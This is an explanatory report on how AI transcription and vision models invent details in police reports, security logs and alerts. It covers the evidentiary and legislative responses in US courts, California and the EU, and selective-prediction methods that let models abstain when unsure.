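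A false detail in a wanted description can do more damage. Police might broadcast an alert for a man in a red jacket when his jacket is black. If 500 people are nearby and 5 per cent of them are wearing red, 25 people match the colour, and the man the police want is not among them. When a patrol stops one of the 25 because of his red jacket, the jacket is no evidence that he was in the car park, even though it appears to confirm the description.

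An AI-generated alert can also reach the public without any police review. Cowboy State Daily reports that CrimeRadar, an app that turns police radio audio into written summaries, announced a "possible homicide" behind an apartment complex in Gillette, Wyoming, and classified it as a fatality. Sheriff's Lieutenant Dan Maul checked the incident and found that nobody had died and that deputies had arrested a woman on an outstanding warrant during a traffic stop.

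The summary carried a warning that readers should verify the information. Its page also showed that a user had edited the entry, so it isn't certain that the software wrote every part of it. Maul knew of nobody other than the newspaper who had contacted the sheriff's office about the supposed killing, so the direct harm seems to have been small. Other false reports from the app had more effect:

- In Sumrall, Mississippi, the app reported a shooting with several victims. Police found no victims, suspects or weapons, but worried residents called, and a school asked whether it should lock down.
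- In Waco, Texas, CrimeRadar and other apps indicated that someone had shot an officer. The radio traffic came from a police training exercise.
- In Albemarle County, Virginia, the app reported that an 11-year-old had overdosed at school and was not breathing. Medical crews did respond to a call, but the child had not overdosed and had never stopped breathing.

The Waco report may have been a fair summary of what people said on the radio. If so, the software mistook an exercise for a real event, and a perfect transcript would not have prevented the error. The Gillette report is harder to explain, and Maul could not work out where the homicide had come from. Speech software sometimes invents violence. Cowboy State Daily cites *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through the transcription system Whisper. About 1 per cent of the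 transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 per cent of these inventions included potentially harmful material, such as violence. It is not known whether CrimeRadar uses Whisper.

### One source that looks like two

The guard's log mentions a crowbar. A police officer copies this detail into a report, and a detective summarises the report for a prosecutor. The guard rereads the log and mentions the crowbar in his witness statement. The prosecutor now has three documents that agree with the log, but the crowbar in all four comes from one answer by an AI model.

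Running the model again doesn't solve the problem. In the daylight example from the previous section, 5 per cent of passers-by wore red, and a report of a red jacket had a likelihood ratio of 30, which made it 61 per cent likely that the jacket was red. For two reports, the combined ratio is

P(first "red" | red) / P(first "red" | not red) × P(second "red" | first "red", red) / P(second "red" | first "red", not red)

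If the two runs made their mistakes independently, the second ratio would also be 30, and the combined figure would be 900. But both runs use the same clip and the same model, so whatever misled the model the first time, such as a reddish street lamp, is still there. If the second run repeats a correct "red" 95 per cent of the time and a false one 80 per cent of the time, the second ratio is only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2.

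| Relation between the two runs | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the jacket is red |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 900 | 98% |
| Second run usually repeats the first | 36 | 65% |
| Second run always repeats the first | 30 | 61% |
| Infrared clip with no colour information | 1 | 5% |

The 80 and 95 per cent are invented, and the real figures must come from tests on footage with known colours. Someone who treats the runs as independent will be 98 per cent sure of a colour when they should be closer to 65 per cent sure. In infrared footage, even a hundred matching descriptions would add no evidence of the colour. Disagreement is more informative, because if one run gives "red" and the other "blue", at least one of them is wrong.

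A different model may make different mistakes, but it may also have learned the same associations from similar training text. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used one model to judge whether recordings supported the events that other models reported, and they warn that the judge may share failure modes with those models. They therefore compared its judgments with human labels on 100 events, and it agreed on 96. It accepted one of the 25 events that people had classed as unsupported. With so few cases, the true share of unsupported events it would accept could plausibly be almost one in five.

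A checking model of this kind can help find errors if somebody has measured it against people, but it does not count as a second witness. Better corroboration would come from a camera on another side of the car park, the jacket itself, or a witness who gave an account before reading the log. Someone who hasn't seen the description can interpret the clip independently, but they can't see the jacket's colour in infrared either.

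### Errors and harm from video descriptions

The frog, the Australian threat and the CrimeRadar reports all came from audio. No publicly reported case seems to show that a false detail in a description generated from video led to a wrongful arrest, a dismissal or a mistaken court decision. The best-documented effect is the alarm that false alerts about fires or intruders caused home-camera owners. Face recognition software, which matches faces and doesn't write descriptions, had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

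The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring. Few police products are known to describe images, and Sims noted that the accuracy of Code Four's video analysis had not yet been established. Someone the police suspect because of an invented crowbar may also never learn that software wrote the description. If the department keeps only the edited report, even a thorough investigator might blame the officer for the software's error.

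Mustafa and Husain gave 27 public recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes, to four systems that process video and sound. The systems listed events such as handcuffing or Taser use, and a judge model found no adequate support in the recording for 13.6 to 29.5 per cent of them, depending on the system. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cloud model, was 14.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the audio component from their own system, which had done best, its rate was almost the same, at 13.9 per cent. Mistakes of this kind therefore don't depend on misheard speech.

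These rates are rough. The judge counted partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported, so not all the events in that category were invented. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, and the researchers ran each system only once. No police force has used the researchers' own system.

The systems also attributed between 27.7 and 47.6 per cent of the utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, for instance to a member of the public when an officer had spoken. The record can therefore quote a threat accurately but attribute it to the wrong person.

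Each event came with a start and end time, so a reviewer can check it faster by going straight to that moment in the recording. But Mustafa and Husain point out that a timestamp can also make a false statement look as though someone has already checked it. They did not test whether reviewers open the recording. Their answer key had a similar problem, because two models drafted the list of events and two people corrected it. Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the people who corrected them.

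### Mistakes in officers' own reports

Supporters of these tools can reply that officers also make mistakes when they write reports without them. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) notes that officers also omit details, and that an automated tool may encourage people to pay more attention to omissions. Police1 reports that a federal judge identified discrepancies between official accounts and video evidence in litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago. At least one agent had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, but people gave unreliable accounts long before such tools existed.

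There doesn't seem to be a study comparing the accuracy of AI-generated and officer-written reports on the same recordings. Adams et al. come closest because they used reports from a randomised trial, but they measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors. The Federation of American Scientists memo mentions that police in Oklahoma City tried comparing AI-generated reports with officer-written ones, but it doesn't give the result. Mustafa and Husain tested only machines, so their results can't show whether an officer would have done better on the same recordings.

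A fair test would randomly assign incidents to officers who write unaided and officers who edit an AI draft. Researchers would then check every claim in the finished reports against the footage and look for omissions. The finished reports matter more than the raw drafts because an officer may remove some of the software's errors and overlook others. Researchers would also need to rate how serious each error is. A wrong street number is unlikely to change the strength of a case, but *Responsible AI in criminal justice* warns that an addition or omission can strengthen a weak case or weaken a strong one.

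Even if officers and AI models had equal error rates, their errors would be distributed differently. An officer who tends to misjudge colours at night affects only their own reports, while a model with the same weakness affects every customer who uses it. Two departments could then produce matching false descriptions without any contact. If somebody noticed the weakness, the provider could correct it for all customers in one update.

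## What courts and legislators require of machine-written records

Suppose the police arrest a man for breaking into cars, and the guard's log, which mentions a red jacket and a crowbar, goes into the case file. A judge may read some version of the log within days, and a jury might hear about it a year later, under much stricter rules. Nearly all the court orders and statutes on machine-written records so far concern drafts made from audio or from an officer's own account, and they only partly apply to descriptions of video.

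### Two orders from Maricopa County

After an arrest without a warrant, a judge or court commissioner decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the offence. Most rules about admissible evidence don't apply at this stage, so the decision often rests on the officer's written narrative. In November 2026, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona had to decide how much weight to give a narrative that software had helped write.

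ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes the first case. A state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October on suspicion of drink-driving. The report described a speed of over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone, a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes and six out of six signs of impairment in an eye-movement test. According to a note at the end, an AI tool called Truleo had helped generate the report, and all the facts came from the officer's account. The court papers did not include that account. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether the trooper or the software had written the allegations. He therefore could not determine probable cause, and he released the driver.

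Fenzel said at the hearing that the case could still go forward despite the order, according to Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*. Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI* reports that prosecutors later charged the man, who then missed his arraignment.

The second case began on 12 November with a domestic disturbance in Gilbert, a town near Phoenix. The officer acknowledged using Draft One and said the report matched their own recollection. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony charge of aggravated assault, for a reason unrelated to AI: the narrative gave too little information on whether the alleged victim had reasonably feared imminent injury. It mentioned no specific threats and no movement towards the victim. Fenzel did find probable cause for the remaining charges, both misdemeanours, but added that the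 evidence had limited weight because he had little information about how much generative AI had contributed.

So the same uncertainty led to a release in one case and only a caution in the other. The wording of the disclosures may help explain the difference. The trooper's note referred to an original account that the court did not have, while the Gilbert officer vouched for the narrative from memory. Neither order binds other judges. Gilbert police told ABC15 that they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had made such findings or raised such concerns.

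Prosecutors had already begun looking for better wording. On 10 November, Tom Van Dorn of the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies a sample disclosure, but admitted that the office had no definitive answer on what judges wanted. An officer who signs it declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. The officer also declares that they supplied all the facts and that AI did not independently establish any.

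An officer who typed notes and had software tidy them could sign this truthfully. It fits Draft One less well, because that software selects facts from a transcript. If the mention of a crowbar came from a model that analysed the picture, the officer could not honestly sign it.

Defending the state police's use of Truleo, a spokesman told Pereira and Watts that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor reviews the report. But a commissioner who sees only the narrative can't tell whether the trooper checked it.

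In both cases, the officer who signed had at least been at the scene. A guard who copies a description of fixed-camera footage may not have seen the incident at all. The original missing from his record is the clip, which is easier to supply than a recollection. If the police attached a few seconds of footage to the arrest papers, the commissioner could see that the picture has no colour.

### Who the witness is

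At trial, a witness normally promises to tell the truth, describes what he or she perceived and answers questions from the other side. A model can't be a witness. If the guard saw the crowbar on his monitor, he is the witness. If he copied the description without looking, he can say from his own knowledge only that the software produced it.

The next question is whether the description is hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can question the person who made the statement. But the US Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as an assertion by a person, so text that a machine produced on its own is generally not hearsay.

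A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), where the prosecution used a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates on it. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

Incident records mix human statements with machine output. A guard's log is his own statement, but it contains the model's description. When an officer edits and signs a machine-written draft, the whole text becomes the officer's statement, including any invented detail, such as a crowbar. Prosecutors in a federal criminal trial usually can't submit a police report in place of testimony from the officer who observed the events. The officer has to testify but may first refresh his or her memory from the report, so the false detail can still reach the jury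 as a recollection.

Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts amendments to the evidence rules, describes a gap in those rules in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He says the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes widening the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Under Bellin's proposal, the defence could object as soon as a guard repeated the software's output, and the existing hearsay exceptions would determine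 which AI statements a court should admit.

The proposal is attractive mainly because judges already know the hearsay rules well. Its weakness may be the exceptions, which rest on reasons for trusting people. For instance, courts admit routine business records partly because someone with knowledge supplied the information and the business depends on its accuracy. A camera system also produces its descriptions routinely, but that doesn't make a colour it guessed any more likely to be right.

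### The clip and the certificate

The older best evidence rule gives better protection against false visual details. To prove what a recording shows, a party in a federal trial must normally produce the recording itself. The rule has exceptions, for example when the file no longer exists and the party did not destroy it in bad faith. If the guard knows about the crowbar only from the camera system, the prosecution needs the clip, and the jurors can look at the man's hand themselves.

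This protection is limited because many decisions are made before a trial or without one. Stanley (2024) points out in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the ACLU, that in minor cases the police report is often the only account other than the defendant's used to decide charges, plea bargains and sentences. The rule also doesn't bind an insurer or employer who reads the log.

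The party offering a record must also authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. A technician could certify that the camera system produced this log entry at 2.14 am and that nobody has altered it since. A matching hash would support the claim that the entry is unaltered, but neither the certification nor the hash would show that the man had a crowbar.

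Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), a rule on authentication, blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability by mentioning evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". Critics object to this, but a memo to Furman's committee warned that abolishing the rule could make simple machine evidence harder to authenticate. A Texas Law Review essay, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, examines what might happen if the rule disappeared.

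### Testing the method

Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert testimony than the one for authentication. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. If an expert relies on AI, the judge examines that too. But a party might avoid the test by having someone who merely "pressed the button" introduce the AI output, as in Furman's example of face recognition.

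Proposed Rule 707, which is not law, would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee took public comments until February 2026, receiving more than 70 in writing and holding two hearings, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). On 7 May 2026, it settled on a revised text but decided not to seek publication yet. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the process, left the rule for further study.

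The committee heard from experts on 15 October. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

The revised draft is still useful, because it sets out the questions that a careful judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. The accompanying note lists points for the judge to consider, which can be applied to the guard's log:

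| Point in the draft note | The red jacket and the crowbar |
|---|---|
| Are the inputs sufficient for a valid output? | An infrared clip can't support "red". A crowbar one pixel thick is doubtful. |
| Did anyone validate the process in similar circumstances? | Tests on clear daylight photographs don't cover a dark car park. |
| What records does the system keep, and can anyone reproduce the output? | The provider may have deleted the frames or withdrawn the model. |
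| Have independent bodies evaluated it? | There appears to be no published error rate for clothing and carried objects in surveillance images described by cloud VLMs. |
| Does the other side know enough about how and why it works? | The provider may keep its prompt secret. |

"Red" should fail at the first point, however accurate the model is on average. "Crowbar" is harder to judge. If the model had a low error rate on similar clips, the description could pass and still be wrong about this man, because the test evaluates the method rather than each output.

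The rule may not cover the log. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, and an ordinary witness can say that a man was carrying a crowbar. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the description needs no expert. The defence could reply that jurors know from experience how people see things but not how a VLM turns pixels into words, and that judging colour from infrared footage takes expertise in any case. The draft doesn't settle this. The rule's greatest limitation for police reports is probably that it may not apply once an officer has edited and signed the text, because the court may then treat the text as the officer's own statement.

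The original version would have covered "machine-generated" evidence. The American Association for Justice, an organisation of trial lawyers, objected that this could subject ordinary surveillance footage to the stricter test. The rule could then have kept out a clip that exposes a false description. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence, but defines it broadly enough that parties might still argue over whether the rule covers cameras that process their pictures with AI. Other critics worry about the cost of experts, especially for people with little money. On the other side, the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

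### An enhanced video in Washington

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a case about a shooting outside a bar near Seattle, a court excluded AI-enhanced video. The defence wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that its expert had enhanced with Topaz Labs software, and the prosecution objected.

The trial judge applied the *Frye* test, which asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. He found that forensic video analysts did not accept this one. The software had added pixels to the original video by a process that nobody could inspect, and the result showed the model's prediction of how the scene should look. The jury could still see the original video.

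A VLM that writes "crowbar" also fills a gap with something plausible, so the same objection could apply to its description. But another court might treat the two differently, because jurors can compare a sentence with the clip, whereas they may not be able to tell which parts of an enhanced video the software added. *Puloka* is also a single trial-court ruling from a state that uses *Frye* rather than Rule 702. The excluded video came from the defence, which shows that strict reliability rules can limit defendants as well as prosecutors.

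### Drafts, labels and what the defence can obtain

A defence lawyer needs the software's first draft to find out whether the software or the officer introduced the crowbar into the report. If the draft mentions an umbrella, the officer changed it to a crowbar. If the draft already mentions a crowbar, the lawyer can ask what the officer did to check.

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must give the defence material information that favours the accused. Stanley asks whether this includes the AI draft. Prosecutors can't disclose a draft that nobody kept. An Axon executive said in a webinar for prosecutors that the company did not store the draft, "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". Axon has since planned the optional feature for saving drafts.

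In California, agencies no longer have that choice. SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code. Its main requirements are:

- The official report must identify every AI program used, as California Legislature's *SB 524* specifies, and must carry the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", quoted by BillTrack50.
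- The officer who prepared the report must sign it and verify its contents.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- An audit trail must identify who used AI to create the report, who edited it and what video footage the software used, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*.

The law firm LCW advises that agencies must keep all drafts. California Penal Code section 13663 defines a first draft more narrowly, as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If a tool generates three versions and an officer edits each, the narrower definition covers only the first, but a cautious agency would keep all three.

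LCW also notes that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement for legal purposes. This rule is fair to an officer who deleted an invented crowbar, since the defence shouldn't be able to present the deleted sentence as the officer's earlier account. The draft can still show that the crowbar came from the software.

Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires less than California's law. A police report written wholly or partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. Agencies must also have a policy on generative AI. Utah does not require the first draft to be kept, as California does, so a Utah defendant may learn that software helped write the report but have no way of finding out which parts it wrote.

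California's legislators mainly had audio in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 524* (2025), describes tools that process body-camera audio. The law covers AI-written police reports in general, though, so it would also apply to drafts made from pictures. It covers only reports by members of law enforcement agencies, which excludes a guard's log, a store's security file and a home-camera alert.

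An invented detail, such as a crowbar, can get from a guard's log into a police report without being labeled as AI-generated. An officer who reads the log and types "the suspect carried a crowbar" into a report by hand may not know that a model wrote the sentence. It is debatable whether such a report counts as partly AI-generated, and in practice the question is unlikely to come up.

The audit trail also only identifies the footage. Whether the footage is kept depends on other rules and on the agency's own schedule, and losing it can hurt a defendant. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that police who fail to preserve evidence that might have helped the defence violate due process only if they acted in bad faith. Routine deletion after 30 days would rarely count as bad faith. The defence may need a subpoena to get footage from a private company's servers, and the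 clip may be gone by the time the lawyer learns it existed.

Someone who has the draft and the clip still can't tell what the software was told to look for. Ontario's rules committee has proposed that parties in civil cases who rely on AI-generated evidence disclose the system, how it was trained and the prompts it was given, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). In November 2026, the proposal was awaiting approval by the province's attorney general. With the prompts, an opponent could see whether the software was asked a leading question such as "Describe the weapon".

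### European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping law enforcement authorities evaluate the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting crimes. Providers of systems for this use will have to meet requirements including accuracy, documentation and automatic logging. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

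A tool that describes a clip doesn't clearly belong in this category. Detectives who use a VLM to decide whether footage supports a witness's story are evaluating evidence with it, but a VLM that only writes "a man carrying a crowbar" creates a record for someone else to evaluate. The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, and a provider could argue that drafting descriptions qualifies. The counterargument is that a description steers the whole investigation when nobody opens the clip. Until regulators or courts decide, a police force can't assume that the software it buys meets the high-risk requirements.

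Data-protection law already applies to machine-written records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most private organisations, requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have mistakes corrected. A separate directive sets similar duties for police. It also requires them to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments, and to take reasonable steps to avoid passing on inaccurate data.

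These duties only partly cover invented details. If the man's jacket happens to be red, the guess in the log is accurate information about him, although the infrared footage doesn't support it. The law might then require no correction, even though the same system will guess wrongly about the next person.

According to the directive's preamble, statements in judicial proceedings rest on people's subjective perception, so the accuracy requirement concerns the fact that someone made the statement, not whether it is true. A police force might argue that the same applies to an AI description. That argument looks weak, because the passage refers to the perceptions of natural persons, and a model does not observe events as a witness does.

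People also have to know about an entry before they can ask for a correction, and police can limit access during an investigation. When someone disputes an entry and nobody can establish the truth, the directive requires police to restrict its use instead of erasing it. Police can also do this when they need the data as evidence. Restriction is better than erasure for a disputed entry about a crowbar, because erasing it would also destroy the proof that the software had made a mistake.

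### Workplace accident files

American employers who must keep injury records have seven days after learning of a recordable injury to complete an incident report. They must describe what the employee was doing just before the incident, what happened and which object or substance caused the harm. They must keep the report for five years. The federal rules contain no special provisions for AI-written answers and don't require employers to keep camera footage with the report.

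If a VLM guesses from two stills that a forklift hit a worker, the employer can copy the guess into the incident report without labelling it as machine-written. Employers must correct their injury log if they discover changes during the five years they have to keep it, but they don't have to update the individual incident reports. The invented collision can therefore stay in the file after everyone involved knows that the worker slipped.

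### Labels, drafts and tests compared

A label, a stored draft and a reliability test each answer a different question about the crowbar:

| Requirement | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Software wrote some of the report | Whether "crowbar" came from the software |
| Retention of the first draft | Whether the draft contained the word | Whether the man had a crowbar |
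| Reliability testing | How often the model invents objects in similar footage | Whether it did so this time |
| Retention of the source footage | What is visible in the man's hand | Anything too small, dark or blurred to see |

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet, and the Maricopa orders show that it can change a decision. Fenzel discounted the two narratives because the officers had admitted using AI. He would have had no such reason to doubt an officer who used the same software without saying so. The orders therefore also show the main weakness of disclosure, which is that it can penalise honesty when it is voluntary. Making it compulsory helps only if someone can detect when it is missing, for example by comparing reports with the software's usage records.

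Police agencies and their suppliers object less to the label than to its possible consequences. The Arizona state police insist that the trooper remains the author, which implies that a court should treat the report like any other. Axon's remark about disclosure headaches reflects a practical concern that prosecutors may have to find, review and hand over every stored draft. That burden is real, but an 800-word draft takes up far less space than the video it came from, and most drafts will never matter to a case.

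Civil-liberties groups disagree about whether such safeguards are enough. The EFF supported SB 524 because stored drafts would help defence lawyers and judges see which parts the software wrote. The California Public Defenders Association also backed it, and its director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that "due process requires transparency". Stanley rejects AI drafting altogether. He argues that an officer's memory and a recording are two separate pieces of evidence. In his view, a report generated from the recording only summarises it and can contaminate the officer's memory, and no label or stored draft can restore the officer's independent account.

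Stanley suggests having officers record a spoken account, which software then transcribes and tidies while the agency keeps the audio. The guard could likewise write down what he saw on the monitor before he opens the description. If he saw no crowbar, his notes would contradict the description, and a prosecutor could notice the conflict and settle it by watching the clip.

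## Deciding when the model should decline to answer

A label or a stored draft helps people trace the invented crowbar after it enters the record. Software can also try to keep it out by withholding any answer that is too likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction and each withheld answer an abstention.

### Coverage and selective risk

A selective system consists of a model that produces answers and a gate that accepts or rejects them. For a question x, the gate g(x) is 1 if the system gives the answer and 0 if it abstains. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With E standing for the average over all questions, two numbers describe the system:

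coverage = E[g]

selective risk = E[loss × g] / E[g]

Suppose a tester asks a camera system for the colour of 1,000 jackets. The system answers 700 times and gets 21 wrong. Coverage is 700 / 1,000, or 70 per cent, and selective risk is 21 / 700, or 3 per cent. The 300 abstentions don't count as errors, but they don't help anyone who needs to know a colour. A vendor can improve either number by making the other worse, so a customer needs to see both.

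The gate usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured what happens as the threshold rises. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. For each question it received up to 18 frames and five options, and had to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The counts of wrong answers here follow from the published percentages:

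| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 70 | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.54 | 292 | 66 | 97.3% | 22.6% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 18 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 1 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 removed 52 wrong answers and 53 right ones. Raising it further to 0.92 removed another 17 wrong answers but also 122 right ones. The selective risk of 1.9 per cent comes from a single error among 52 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Coverage falls in jumps because the model mostly gave round figures such as 0.7 or 0.9, which limits how finely anyone can adjust the threshold.

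The confidence threshold for answering should depend on how much harm an error does. If a wrong detail does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and an abstention does neither, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). For c = 2, that is 67 per cent. For a police record, where a wrong detail might do 19 times as much harm, it is 95 per cent. This calculation works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated confidence of 95 per cent are right 95 per cent of the time. In Ortiz's test, 91 per cent of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were right, which is close to the stated confidence but below the 95 per cent needed for the police record.

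### Which signals a cloud customer can obtain

Any customer who writes the prompt can ask the model to state its confidence. A customer can also ask a model to rate a finished answer, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) got poor results from this in *SIEVES*. They had a VLM rate answers by OpenAI's o3 model from 0 to 100. For each of five test sets, they set a strict limit on selective risk, between 1 and 20 per cent. No rating threshold met the limit on any set while letting through a useful number of answers.

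Token probabilities are harder to get. Ortiz obtained them for Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's developer tools, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach report that providers don't supply them for leading commercial models, including the two they tested. A gate built on token probabilities may therefore stop working when a customer moves to a newer model.

One way to detect guessing, which needs no special access, is to ask the model the same question several times with random word choice switched on. If the answers differ, the model is probably guessing. In the infrared example, "red" had a probability of 30 per cent and no other word was more likely, so five runs would all choose the same word only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

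Comparing five runs of the model would usually miss a false detail that the model gives a high probability, because each run draws from the same probabilities. If "crowbar" has a 95 per cent probability after the words "a man in a red jacket carrying a", all five runs will produce "crowbar" 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), even if the man's hands are empty.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tested agreement among five answers as a signal for when to answer. On photographs with small details, the system could answer 59 per cent of the questions with selective risk limited to 5 per cent. On three other test sets, it could answer none at that limit, presumably because even unanimous answers were wrong too often. Generating five answers per question cost about $9.83 per 100 questions, compared with $1.85 for one answer each.

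Using a second model from another company removes only some shared habits. Zhang blurred the part of the picture that each question was about, then compared which images six models tended to ignore. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.40, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 identical rankings. It averaged 0.51 for pairs from the same model family and 0.37 for pairs from different families. Two models can therefore give the same wrong answer because both ignored the same part of a picture.

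### A checker that looks at image crops

SIEVES, the method of Rodriguez and Rohrbach, asks the answering model for evidence. The model zooms in on the parts of the picture it considers relevant and returns these crops with its answer. A second, smaller model then gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer is correct, whether the crops show the right place, and whether the answer fits the crops. The overall confidence is

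0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × location + 0.1 × fit

If "crowbar" scores 0.8 for correctness but the crop shows the man's shoes, location might score 0.1 and fit might score 0. The overall confidence is then 0.51, and a threshold of 0.7 would keep "crowbar" out of the log.

The checker learned from the answers of a small open model, but it also works with commercial models because it needs only their visible output. Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared it with a plain checker of the same size that had learned to predict only whether an answer was correct. Both checkers received the crops. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while keeping selective risk within the limit:

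| Test set | Limit on selective risk | o3, plain checker | o3, SIEVES | Gemini 3 Pro, plain checker | Gemini 3 Pro, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details) | 5% | 0.0% | 23.1% | 40.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (large photographs) | 1% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| VizWiz (blind people's phone photographs) | 20% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
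| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 3.8% | 8.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

SIEVES did better in every comparison, but most of the coverage figures are low. The 95 per cent on V* Bench is less impressive because Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.3 per cent of those questions correctly without a gate. VizWiz is probably the closest to security footage, because its pictures were taken by people who can't see the screen and are often blurred or badly framed. Even with one wrong answer in five allowed, the system had to abstain on about nine in ten VizWiz questions.

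The table also assumes that the user can find the best threshold for each test set, which requires knowing the correct answers. In a more realistic test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose a threshold on other data and kept it fixed. Each right answer by o3 earned one point, each wrong answer lost two, and abstentions earned nothing. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, and the plain checker averaged 6.6. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, o3 would have earned about 7.5 points by answering every question, so using the plain checker was slightly worse than using no checker.

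SIEVES wouldn't solve the problem of the infrared clip. The model would return a crop of the right jacket, and the checker might give the crop the top score for location but couldn't verify the colour.

| Signal | Can a cloud customer obtain it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Yes, by asking in the prompt | Few distinct values; may hardly fall when evidence is missing |
| Token probabilities | Only for some models | Can stay high when evidence is missing |
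| Agreement across repeated samples | Yes, at about five times the cost for five samples | Misses errors the model makes every time |
| Agreement between models | Yes, with access to a second model | Models tend to neglect the same images |
| Checker for image crops | Yes, if the answering model can return crops | Low coverage at strict limits |

All five require control over the requests to the model, which the owner of a ready-made home camera usually doesn't have.

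### When the footage gets worse

A threshold that works on clear daytime clips may fail on worse ones. An evidence shift is a difference between the footage used to set a threshold and the footage it is later used on. Ortiz created one by cutting the number of frames from 15–18 to 6, then asked the same 300 questions again.

The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, although its error rate without a threshold rose from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage (the share of questions answered) fell from 63.7 to 53.7 per cent, while selective risk (the error rate among those answers) hardly changed, from 9.4 to 9.3 per cent. One question asked how a brown dog was holding a white dog down. With all the frames, the model correctly answered that the brown dog was using its paws and stated a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it chose a wrong answer and still stated a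 confidence of 0.70.

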